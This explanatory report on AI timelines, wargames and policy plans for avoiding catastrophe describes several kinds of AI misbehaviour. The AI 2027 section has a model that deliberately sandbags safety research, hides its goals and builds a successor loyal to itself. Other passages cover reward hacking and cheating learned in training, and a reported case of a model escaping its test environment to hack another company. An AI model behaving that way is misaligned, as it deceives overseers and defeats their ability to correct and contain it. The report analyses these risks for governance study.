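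A simplified calculation shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose AI can now reliably do one-hour tasks, and that automating coding requires AI to do tasks of three working years, or about 6,000 hours. Task length must then double about 12.6 times. The milestone is 69 months away if each doubling takes 5.5 months, and 50 months away if each takes 4 months. With 4-month doublings, lowering the requirement to one working year, or about 2,000 hours, shortens the wait to 44 months.

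*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported changes of this size. Kokotajlo lowered the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because newly tested models had continued the recent fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. These and other changes moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

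Measurements can correct the doubling time, but nobody has measured how long a horizon is needed to automate coding. The required horizon is explicit in the model, but it is still a judgement. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test the assumptions of influential takeoff models and compare their predictions with events, as happens with climate and economic models.

### Scenario scrutiny

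Writing a scenario can also test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. At every point, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting on their incentives. Any step the writer cannot make convincing is a weakness in the proposal.

The group found a weakness in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to pause before either had automated coding, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities to match.

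One-line proposals include the idea that the leading AI company should voluntarily pause if its AI becomes dangerous. The group's post describes a situation from *AI 2027* that can be used to test this idea. The leading company's AI speeds up its research fifty-fold, the company is unsure whether that AI is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Several things have to happen for the pause to work.

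| Step | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The company recognises the danger | The evidence may be ambiguous, and people who want to continue can explain it away |
| Its leaders agree to pause | They could lose revenue, staff and their lead, and their government may object |
| Competitors do not overtake it | The Chinese company reaches the same point in two months and has every reason to go on |
| Researchers make the AI safe in time | Nobody knows whether this takes two months or two years |
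| The company resumes only when it is safe | Someone has to judge this while under pressure to restart |

The third step is the hardest to write. If the safety work takes six months, the competitor has four months to move ahead with an AI that may be just as dangerous. A writer could give the company a longer lead, but nothing in the proposal would create one. Competitors could pause too, but they would want proof that everyone else had stopped, which would turn the proposal into an agreement with verification.

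The one-line version could still succeed if the safety problem turned out to be easy, or if the pause alarmed governments into acting. Its supporters would then have to say how likely either of these is. The group suggests that people with modest proposals ask how much they had to change their usual expectations about the future before the proposal made a difference.

A policy can pass this test and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should insist on seeing but should not treat as enough to award the contract. Writing a scenario can also create false confidence, because people tend to judge events more likely when they can easily imagine them. Brookings (2020) warns that planners who rely on a single scenario are more prone to anchoring, in which a first estimate distorts later ones.

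One reader of the post objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests could mislead. The group does allow for irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it. But a good writer can make a weak step sound convincing, and a single writer still decides what every government and company does, while an exercise leaves those decisions to other people.

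### Three exercises

Three exercises with published results have quite different designs. The AI Futures Project describes its game on its *About Us* page. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop in Ottawa that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

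| | AI Futures Project's game | Intelligence Rising | Ottawa workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | More than 30, four hours each | 43, from September 2020 to July 2024 | One day, 26 March 2025 |
| Size | 8–14 players | Usually 8–12 players | About 30 participants |
| Who took part | Included researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists | Mostly people with some knowledge of AI, including students, think-tank staff and AI company staff | Security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives |
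| Format | Players pursue the goals of assigned roles | Two teams play governments and two play companies | Groups discuss scenarios written in advance |

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027 of the project's scenario. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war. In some games, the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power.

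The group starts there because it considers this the last point in the story it can predict with any confidence. But the players begin with a close race and a recent theft, so the games provide little evidence about whether a race would have developed. The games also helped shape *AI 2027* and start from its premises, so similarities between the two are not independent support for either.

### What recurred in Intelligence Rising

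In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, usually one from each country. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides all the results at once, sometimes by rolling dice.

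Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies in the games almost always raced when research was public, and that teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing the most advanced AI. In about a third of the more recent games, competition over computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan.

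Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, before anyone reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. This suggests that teams find it easier to pause before they are close to winning, which counts against the one-line proposal above. However, the facilitators thought the earlier pauses were perhaps less realistic.

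### How far players resemble governments

Some of these patterns came from the rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments reacted late. The victory conditions also rewarded power, which gave teams a reason to compete.

The record is also incomplete, because the three facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. The study's claims about what "usually" happened therefore rest partly on memory. The facilitators also designed the game and later helped write the study. Players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these players generally portrayed the Chinese government as more consistent than the American one and at least as careful about safety. This finding mainly reflects how Westerners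 imagine China. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president.

Real leaders might gamble on unsafe AI less readily than players do, because they would have far more to lose and would have advisers and months to think. But many players were already worried about AI risk and raced anyway, which is some evidence that competitive pressure can overcome good intentions. It does not show how likely a government or company would be to do the same. Exercises are better for finding moves that a lone writer might miss, such as an attack by the country in second place, than for estimating how often those moves would happen.

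### The Ottawa workshop

The Ottawa workshop included serving security and intelligence officials, who were mostly absent from the games, but they discussed the future instead of playing it out. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations. They chose five scenarios for 2030, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them: stalled progress, very capable AI just short of AGI, several controllable superintelligences, a single controllable superintelligence, and a superintelligence that nobody controls.

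The group that considered stalled progress concluded that wider use of existing AI would still transform national security. Another group imagined that the United States alone had a controllable superintelligence. Several members thought the main danger was nuclear war, because a rival might strike before the gap grew too large. The group also thought the leading country might sign an agreement, pretend to destroy its system and continue in secret.

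Participants who imagined China in the same position saw no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. After years of watching games end in war, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising had instead become more willing to accept a Chinese lead, especially under an agreement that protected the independence of Western countries. Neither view establishes what a Chinese lead would mean, and the two may differ partly because of the format, since people who discuss a rival's victory don't have to play out the attempt to prevent it.

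Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that their summary does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The discussion shows what some officials and experts feared in early 2025. Participants did not have to choose a move and face another country's response, so the discussion provides little evidence about what their governments would do.

### A chain of plausible steps

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, but never more probable. A long scenario can be improbable even if every step in it is plausible. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps, the probability falls to about 12%.

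The usual reply, which Lifland accepts in the AXRP interview, is that any future will contain many unlikely details, so a scenario should represent a family of similar paths. If spies fail to steal an AI model in March, they may succeed in June, and the story continues much as before. If there is a 50% chance that another event has the same effect whenever one of the ten steps fails, each step has a 95% chance of happening or being replaced, and the family has a probability of about 60%.

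This reply works well for incidental details. The exact goals of a misaligned AI matter little to the plot of *AI 2027* if many other goals would also lead it to seize control. The reply works less well for steps that have no substitute. For example, if AI cannot greatly speed up AI research, the story's rapid takeoff would not happen, whichever month or company the story used. Writers may also stretch the family of scenarios after the event to include whatever happened. To prevent this, they need to say in advance which steps are essential and give a probability for the family as a whole.

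The objection is harder to answer for a plan than for a warning. A disaster may have many routes, and only one has to occur. A plan such as an international slowdown needs governments to agree, inspectors to detect cheating and researchers to make AI safe, and a failure at any of these points could ruin it. People can repair a plan as they go, but they may not have enough time.

The same arithmetic can show where a plan most needs work. Suppose nine of its steps each have a 95% chance of success and the tenth has 50%, which gives the whole plan about a 32% chance. Raising the nine strong steps to 99% would bring that to 46%, while raising the weak one to 90% would bring it to 57%. In *AI 2040*, the weak step looks like getting governments to adopt the plan, since the group estimates that the future will more likely follow one of the other branches.

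## Futures without a binding international agreement

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of *AI 2040*'s six writers estimated how likely each plan is, and all five thought Plan D, the race, was the most likely. Most of the futures they expect contain no verified slowdown. Without one, the outcome depends mainly on how much time developers have to make AI safe and whether they need that time at all.

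### The race

Plan D begins with an American president who promises light regulation. The leading companies automate AI research and go through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed, spending a small share of their resources (at least 1%) on safety. Outsiders learn little beyond what the companies publish about each model and tell officials and auditors in briefings. US policy on China is to reach superintelligence first. The AI Futures Project considers what follows so similar to *AI 2027* that it refers readers to that story's race ending.

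| Milestone | *AI 2027* race ending | Plan D | Speed of AI software research in Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over coding | March 2027 | Early 2030 | 5 times today's |
| AI beats the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | Mid-2030 | 25 times |
| AI is vastly better than them | November 2027 | Late 2030 | 2,000 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | Early 2031 | 10,000 times |

The two stories define the coding milestone slightly differently and start about three years apart, but in both, superintelligence follows within about a year.

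*AI 2027*'s *Takeoff Forecast* dates its milestones by estimating how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, then how much AI would speed up the work. A step that takes people four years takes about two months at 25 times the normal speed. The forecast also accounts for limited computing power. In the scenario, by June 2027 AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast, but compute grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

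These multipliers matter for safety because some tests, and all meetings and votes, still run at human speed. During a two-week safety test, research at 25 times today's speed makes about a year of progress at today's pace. At 250 times, which Plan D reaches in late 2030, it makes almost ten years of progress.

*AI 2027* describes how this could lead to disaster. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain mostly trains its AI to succeed at difficult tasks, and can reward honesty only where someone can check the answer. By September 2027 this training has produced Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and aims to keep growing in knowledge and influence. Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the safety research most likely to expose it. An older model finds that Agent-4 performs better on some safety tasks when random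 noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception. But such probes give false alarms, and every sign could have an innocent explanation.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, but a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to continue. Some retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes itself extremely useful to officials, who give it more and more freedom. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. The United States then builds robots at great speed, and once there are enough of them, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

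DeepCent never catches up in this ending, but it causes harm by giving everyone who wants to continue a reason to do so. The story also depends on an AI that acquires harmful goals and hides them well enough to leave only ambiguous evidence. Clearer evidence might have changed the result of the vote, since one changed vote would have produced a tie.

The AI Futures Project would still object to Plan D even if AI stayed obedient. The introduction to *Plan A* argues that a tiny number of people, or even one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. Rival countries might also go to war to prevent this. The group thinks the heads of the leading AI companies understand the danger and continue because each would rather have that power than leave it to someone worse.

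### Spending a lead on safety

In Plan C, the president spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments. Middle powers including the United Kingdom, France, India and Japan press for a deal to prevent an intelligence explosion. The effort fails because China insists on inspections and the United States will not admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American laboratory reluctantly pauses just before it fully automates research. Its competitors catch up and China gets closer, so the companies tell the president that they can devote 20% of their compute to safety and still move comfortably faster than China. They then resume using AI to improve AI.

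From there the plan follows *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, in which the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain closes the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question the copies separately and find that they contradict one another, eventually gathering enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but it reasons in English, so people can notice any serious plotting. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent has caught up by December 2027.

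A short calculation shows how quickly a lead runs out. If the leader is L months ahead and works at a fraction f of its rival's speed, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − f) months

A two-month lead therefore lasts two months if the leader stops completely and four if it works at half its rival's speed. In an earlier version of the plans, Greenblatt (2025), one of *AI 2040*'s writers, assumed that the leading company in Plan C would have a lead of two to nine months. At half speed, a nine-month lead would give researchers a year and a half. But AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American rivals only one month behind the leader, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The companies' 20% offer in Plan C avoids using up the lead only because it hardly slows anyone down, so it supports more safety research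 without giving researchers much more time.

Theft can also suddenly end a developer's lead. In an interview quoted on the blog thezvi (2026), Paul Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, someone would steal it. The company would then be level with a rival that might be less careful, and waiting would become too risky. A developer that plans to use its lead to slow down therefore needs strong security first.

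OpenBrain makes up for its lost lead with more compute. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the top five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%.

This arrangement keeps people in control but concentrates power. Five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, oversee the merged project, and all of them must approve any change to the AI's governing principles. Every member can read every other member's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it against the rest. The AI's reasoning is also readable, which makes it harder to hide any loyalty the AI has to one person. These safeguards protect the members from one another but give everyone else less protection if the members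 agree among themselves.

China fears that OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute will become an insurmountable lead, and considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. A country that uses up its lead may therefore end up negotiating anyway, when AI is far more powerful and there is much less time.

*AI 2040* was written by people who disagree about how dangerous Plan C is. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance of a misaligned takeover under the plan range from about 20% (Greenblatt) to roughly 70% (Larsen and Kokotajlo).

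Domestic regulation might buy more time than one company's restraint, because it also binds that company's American rivals. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four tentative forms of it:

- a temporary pause in improving the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally;
- minimum shares of compute for serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that others can examine (perhaps 25%);
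- a limit on how capable an AI may be if companies use it to automate AI research;
- a maximum level of risk, as judged by independent assessors.

The group argues that American restraint would slow China too, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to copy. In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading laboratories use around half their compute for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would significantly slow the race. The effect on China depends on how much of its progress comes from copying. If its developers can advance nearly as fast on their own, limits on American laboratories would still let China catch up.

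### Sabotage

In Plan B, the United States tries to lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. The president merges the main American laboratories into one project under presidential control and announces a coalition. Countries that join get access to the best AI, and those that refuse become adversaries. Other governments ask how they can check that the United States is keeping its promises, but it will not admit foreign inspectors. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 advisers are pressing the president either to hand control to the AI or to escalate towards war.

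Greenblatt's earlier version gave Plan B a lead of one to three years, several times as long as Plan C's. That would help if researchers could make AI safe in that time. The AI Futures Project has mixed feelings about Plan B. Apart from war, it worries most that a government might carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown. The country would then race as in Plan D, but with power more concentrated and an enemy already provoked.

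The threat of sabotage could in principle deter a race without anyone carrying it out, much as nuclear arsenals deter attack. Both governments would have to know how close the other was to a dangerous system and roughly agree on what would justify an attack. Neither is easy when the decisive progress happens in software. Governments can also turn to sabotage while pursuing other strategies. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon draws up plans for strikes on Chinese data centres while the official policy is to win the race.

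### Four survival stories

In most of the futures above, people depend on a delay to stay in control. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, considers a wider range of ways humanity might survive. It begins with a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and each can fail in two ways.

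| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, talent and money all suggest that it will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world must agree, although each country gains by continuing |
| Alignment | AI's own goals keep it from destroying humanity | Scarce resources, and people's attempts to control AI, create conflicts of interest |
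| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards |

Of the four ways to avoid catastrophe, only the ban requires collective prohibition. The other three could work without an international agreement, though an agreement might make alignment and oversight more likely by giving researchers time.

Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving only if it lasts a few thousand years, so a shortage of training data that delayed AI for decades might not help much. Disaster may not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs running much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough. A ban would have to last as long as the danger. Governments could ban only AI above some level of ability, but that line would be fuzzy. Banning all machine learning would be clearer but would mean giving up far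 more.

The philosophers count extinction as a failure to survive, along with a drastic, long-lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of control in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their personal lives, although the AI Futures Project would presumably call that a takeover.

To estimate the overall risk, Cappelen and colleagues suppose that each layer of protection has failed and ask how likely the next one is to fail too. They then multiply:

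P(destruction) = P(no technical barrier) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. They conclude that someone who wants to rule out any significant risk must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. The confidence required depends on what counts as significant. To get the risk below 1%, each story needs about a 68% chance of success after the earlier ones have failed. A person might reasonably believe that of one or two stories, but it is harder to believe of all four.

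The words "given that" matter because the same conditions can defeat several protections together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of an intense race. If there is a race, a ban, alignment and oversight each have a 90% chance of failing. If there isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each protection then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and a forecaster who rates them separately and multiplies the results will get a 12.5% chance that all three fail. The true chance is (0.9^3 + 0.1^3)/2, or 36.5%. If technical barriers also fail half the time, independently of the race, the overall risk is about 18% instead of 6%.

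What people should do also depends on which story they are counting on. Those counting on technical barriers need to do very little, while those counting on a ban should prepare to use an AI accident to win support for one. Those counting on alignment might try to create conditions in which AI systems are content to coexist with people, and those counting on oversight should invest in monitoring.

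### Tools, defences and slow adoption

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit in California, published two positive scenarios for 2035 in a project called AI Pathways, which is separate from the Metaculus workshop of the same name. In one, developers hold back from highly autonomous general-purpose agents and focus on AI tools that help people with particular tasks. In the other, many groups develop AI in a decentralised way, and technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity, stay ahead of those that threaten them.

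The tool scenario resembles a partial ban that people may adopt by custom or regulation. Companies already sell AI agents, so its supporters have to explain why nobody would build more autonomous ones for profit or military advantage. The decentralised scenario relies on widely distributed oversight and avoids the concentration of power that comes with Plan C. It works only if defence is easier than attack, which Katzke and Bullock doubted anyone could know in advance. Both scenarios are useful as goals, but they are not evidence that competition would lead to either one.

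*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a reason to expect a good outcome without much coordination. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work, before it affects much of the economy. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm.

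Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They expect people to keep control of what AI is allowed to do, through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. They favor making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers because they think that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

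Companies may not remain slow to adopt AI if AI can do the work of adoption. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that companies are slow to adopt computers partly because they need specialists to install and run them, while a sufficiently capable AI could do that work and even plan staff training. He still considers regulation a very strong reason to expect delay.

*AI 2027* also requires much less adoption than this debate suggests, because its intelligence explosion happens inside one company before most businesses have changed at all. A supporter of the normal-technology view who rejects this scenario has to deny either that automated research would speed up AI so much or that the resulting AI could turn its intelligence into power. Narayanan and Kapoor question both claims. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan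 A* (2026), rejects the belief that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and says that people on each side struggle to take the other's intuition seriously.

We are learning more quickly about the speed of AI research than about AI's power. Christiano says data from Anthropic and METR are consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past six to twelve months, even after diminishing returns and compute shortages. That counts against the claim that research must stay slow, but it is little evidence of how far an AI could get against people trying to stop it.

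### Whether to race

In three lectures on AI takeover in November 2026, Christiano said the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes precautions will make it much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking only for himself.

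Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that neither an ordinary citizen nor the American president could stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but the definition doesn't require it. He calls any such estimate subjective. In the interview, he also estimated about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

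The argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores and the models learn to pursue them, sometimes by cheating or lying. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano and Kokotajlo point to an incident in which a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the model was looking for an answer key. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the AI did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

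Much of the disagreement is about those two exceptions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi and largely agrees with Christiano, expects many people to doubt that a similar incident with a far more capable model could grow until nobody could reverse it. The AI might stop once it got its reward, or people might notice in time. The incident is good evidence that AI can break out of a test and attack outsiders to get a high score, but weaker evidence that a future system would go on to seize a country.

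A race to build advanced AI can be dangerous even for the team in the lead. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish wins. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. So can better information about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take fewer precautions to get ahead.

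Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country has a strong reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. But a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before the leading country finished building it, would be hard to control, and could let whoever commanded it escape democratic limits. The assumption that justifies racing therefore also strengthens the case against it. This reasoning doesn't show that a country should slow down alone, since a rival might then take the same risks and win.

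Supporters of an American lead make their best case when they treat the lead as a means of setting rules. Chips for Peace, a proposal published by Lawfare, would have the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and prevent outsiders from undercutting these commitments. Countries would have a reason to join, and the plan would not require China's agreement. The coalition could take precautions as long as it stayed ahead.

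The plan works only if the members have a large enough lead to give some of it up, and then do so. The Toda Peace Institute objects to a similar coalition of democracies proposed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. It argues that democracies weaken their standing as rule-makers when they exclude others from writing the rules, and that risks on this scale require governance beyond one bloc. Companies also have a commercial interest in talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America must win the "AI War". That interest is a reason to check how close China is, though the claim of a race may still be true.

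An example with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. A future in which the leader finishes first and controls its AI has a value of 1, and one in which nobody controls the AI has a value of 0. If the leader races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first. If it slows down alone, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and an 80% chance of keeping control if it does. The rival rushes in either case.

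| Chance that a rushed AI stays under control | Value if the rival wins and keeps control | Value of racing | Value of slowing down alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Racing is better in the first row. Slowing down becomes better if a rushed AI is harder to control, or if a rival's victory would be less terrible. People who favour racing do not accept that rushing would probably make the winner lose control of its AI, or they think a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as an AI takeover. Their opponents do not accept that the winner would control the AI it built. Supporters of the normal-technology view reject an assumption that both sides share, that there is a single decisive prize to win.

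In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former US Defense Department official, distinguishes between two races. He argues that the United States must win its economic and military competition with China while avoiding a race to superintelligence. A government could then keep adopting useful AI and strengthening its defences without automating AI research as fast as possible. But both races use the same chips, companies and researchers, so a rival may not be able to tell which one the country is running.

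## Futures in which an international agreement averts catastrophe

An international agreement could let each government see what the others' developers are doing, and could then slow or stop the most dangerous work. *AI 2040*'s Plan A would slow that work, while Plan S and a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would stop it.

### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

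In the story, AI disrupts some professions in 2027 and 2028, though it still needs human management, and becomes the leading issue of the 2028 US election. Several alarming incidents then convince the government that it cannot control events while the race continues, and in 2029 the president proposes joint regulation to China. Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

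The two governments declare where their AI chips are and admit each other's inspectors. For about six months, developers train no new models while engineers install equipment for checking compliance. Existing models remain available to customers. Over the next year or two, most other major countries join in return for access to the best AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The group becomes known as the Consortium.

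The Consortium leaves each government to regulate its own companies but lets it see what the others allow. If something alarms a government, it can complain, bargain or threaten. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this would look more like the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together constantly even as the Soviets spied on the atomic bomb project, than like a treaty signing.

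Research resumes in 2030. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still train and sell AI, but only up to a capability limit that the United States and China raise together. Most of the improvement comes from extra compute. Kokotajlo considers a bigger version of a familiar design only slightly riskier than the original, whereas safety methods that used to work could fail on a new kind of AI.

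Around 2035, AI matches the best human experts in almost every profession, and the Consortium stops there. Without the deal, AI would have reached this level in 2030, and superintelligence would have followed about two months later. Companies can still run more copies of the AI they have, and the copies do so much work that only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. During this middle period, people rely on containing AI systems they do not yet trust.

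Vast numbers of these AIs help researchers study alignment. By 2040 researchers are confident that they have solved it. Governments then give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence arrives the same year. Alexander says the story moves this quickly for narrative flow, and that if the AIs thought they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. Kokotajlo also says the pause could continue until alignment is solved.

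### Four principles

Kokotajlo lists five main dangers from superintelligence: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists and criminals. Plan A's four principles deal mostly with the first three.

| Principle | What it requires | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Buy time | Developers may not use AI to improve AI as fast as possible | Loss of control, because researchers get time to find and fix problems |
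| Total research transparency | Companies publish their training methods and the activity logs of the data centres where they train AI | Hidden biases and loyalties, unsafe practices and cheating |
| Broad diffusion | Companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders | Concentration of power, and war started by countries that fear falling behind |
| Reversibility | If the deal collapses, governments can destroy the data centres that companies built under it | A new race even faster than the one the deal stopped |

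Kokotajlo considers buying time the most important principle and transparency the second most important. Together they bring about much of the diffusion of AI capabilities, because a company six months behind can catch up if progress is steady and methods are public. In an intelligence explosion, the same six months could leave it hopelessly behind.

Anyone could see how a company trained its AI, so if a chatbot seemed to favour its maker or a political candidate, outside experts could look for the cause in its training. Customers' conversations would stay private. Companies would also not release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, because terrorists or covert projects could remove the safeguards and use the models.

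Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought a more ordinary form of auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo worries that companies or governments could deceive or corrupt the auditors, but he thinks total transparency may be the least likely part of the plan to happen. The United States would lose its lead in algorithms, since China could read the methods, though it would keep its lead in compute under the deal.

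How easily the slowdown can be reversed matters because the world keeps building data centres during it. Kokotajlo thinks that if superintelligence was a year away in 2029, it might be only a month away by 2033 once everyone started racing again. America therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, so that each can seize the other's. They could also design chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending a code.

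Tom Davidson suggests banning new data centres but letting developers improve software. If that deal collapsed, countries would still need time to build the extra compute. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful compute would also let developers choose a safer design even if it were, say, ten times less efficient.

Unemployment and misuse need separate policies. To address unemployment, governments in the story limit the number of new chips and robots, let companies trade permits for them, and give citizens the proceeds as a dividend. Kokotajlo proposes countering terrorists with better defences and AI that refuses dangerous requests, but admits that this is his least satisfying answer.

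### What the writers assume

*Introducing Plan A* makes the United States wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The story therefore explores whether the plan would work under a very good American government, not whether the country will have one. The plan depends heavily on this assumption because the president has to act before a catastrophe, overrule the leading AI companies, and make them publish their most valuable secrets. *Introducing Plan A* predicts strong opposition from these companies. Later presidents have to keep the policy through the elections of 2032 and 2036.

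Some of the later good judgement in the scenario comes from trustworthy AI forecasters and advisers, which help voters and politicians in the 2030s see where each policy would lead. But these tools are still immature in 2029, so they do little to explain why the president makes the right choice then.

The deal also comes only about a year before companies would have fully automated AI research. Kokotajlo's own median forecast for that automation is the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, there is at least an even chance that a deal in 2029 would come too late.

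Finally, alignment has to be solvable in the time available. Kokotajlo thinks it probably is if governments carry out Plan A really well, but he does not expect that people will actually solve it in time.

### Two ways to stop

In *AI 2040*'s version of Plan S, people keep using existing AI, and companies can build data centres to run it, but nobody creates new models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if all progress had stopped in mid-2026, existing models would have changed society over the following 20 years about as much as the internet did. The AI Futures Project thinks that in the best versions of Plan S, the world would stop creating new models for several years, plan a safe way forward and then resume.

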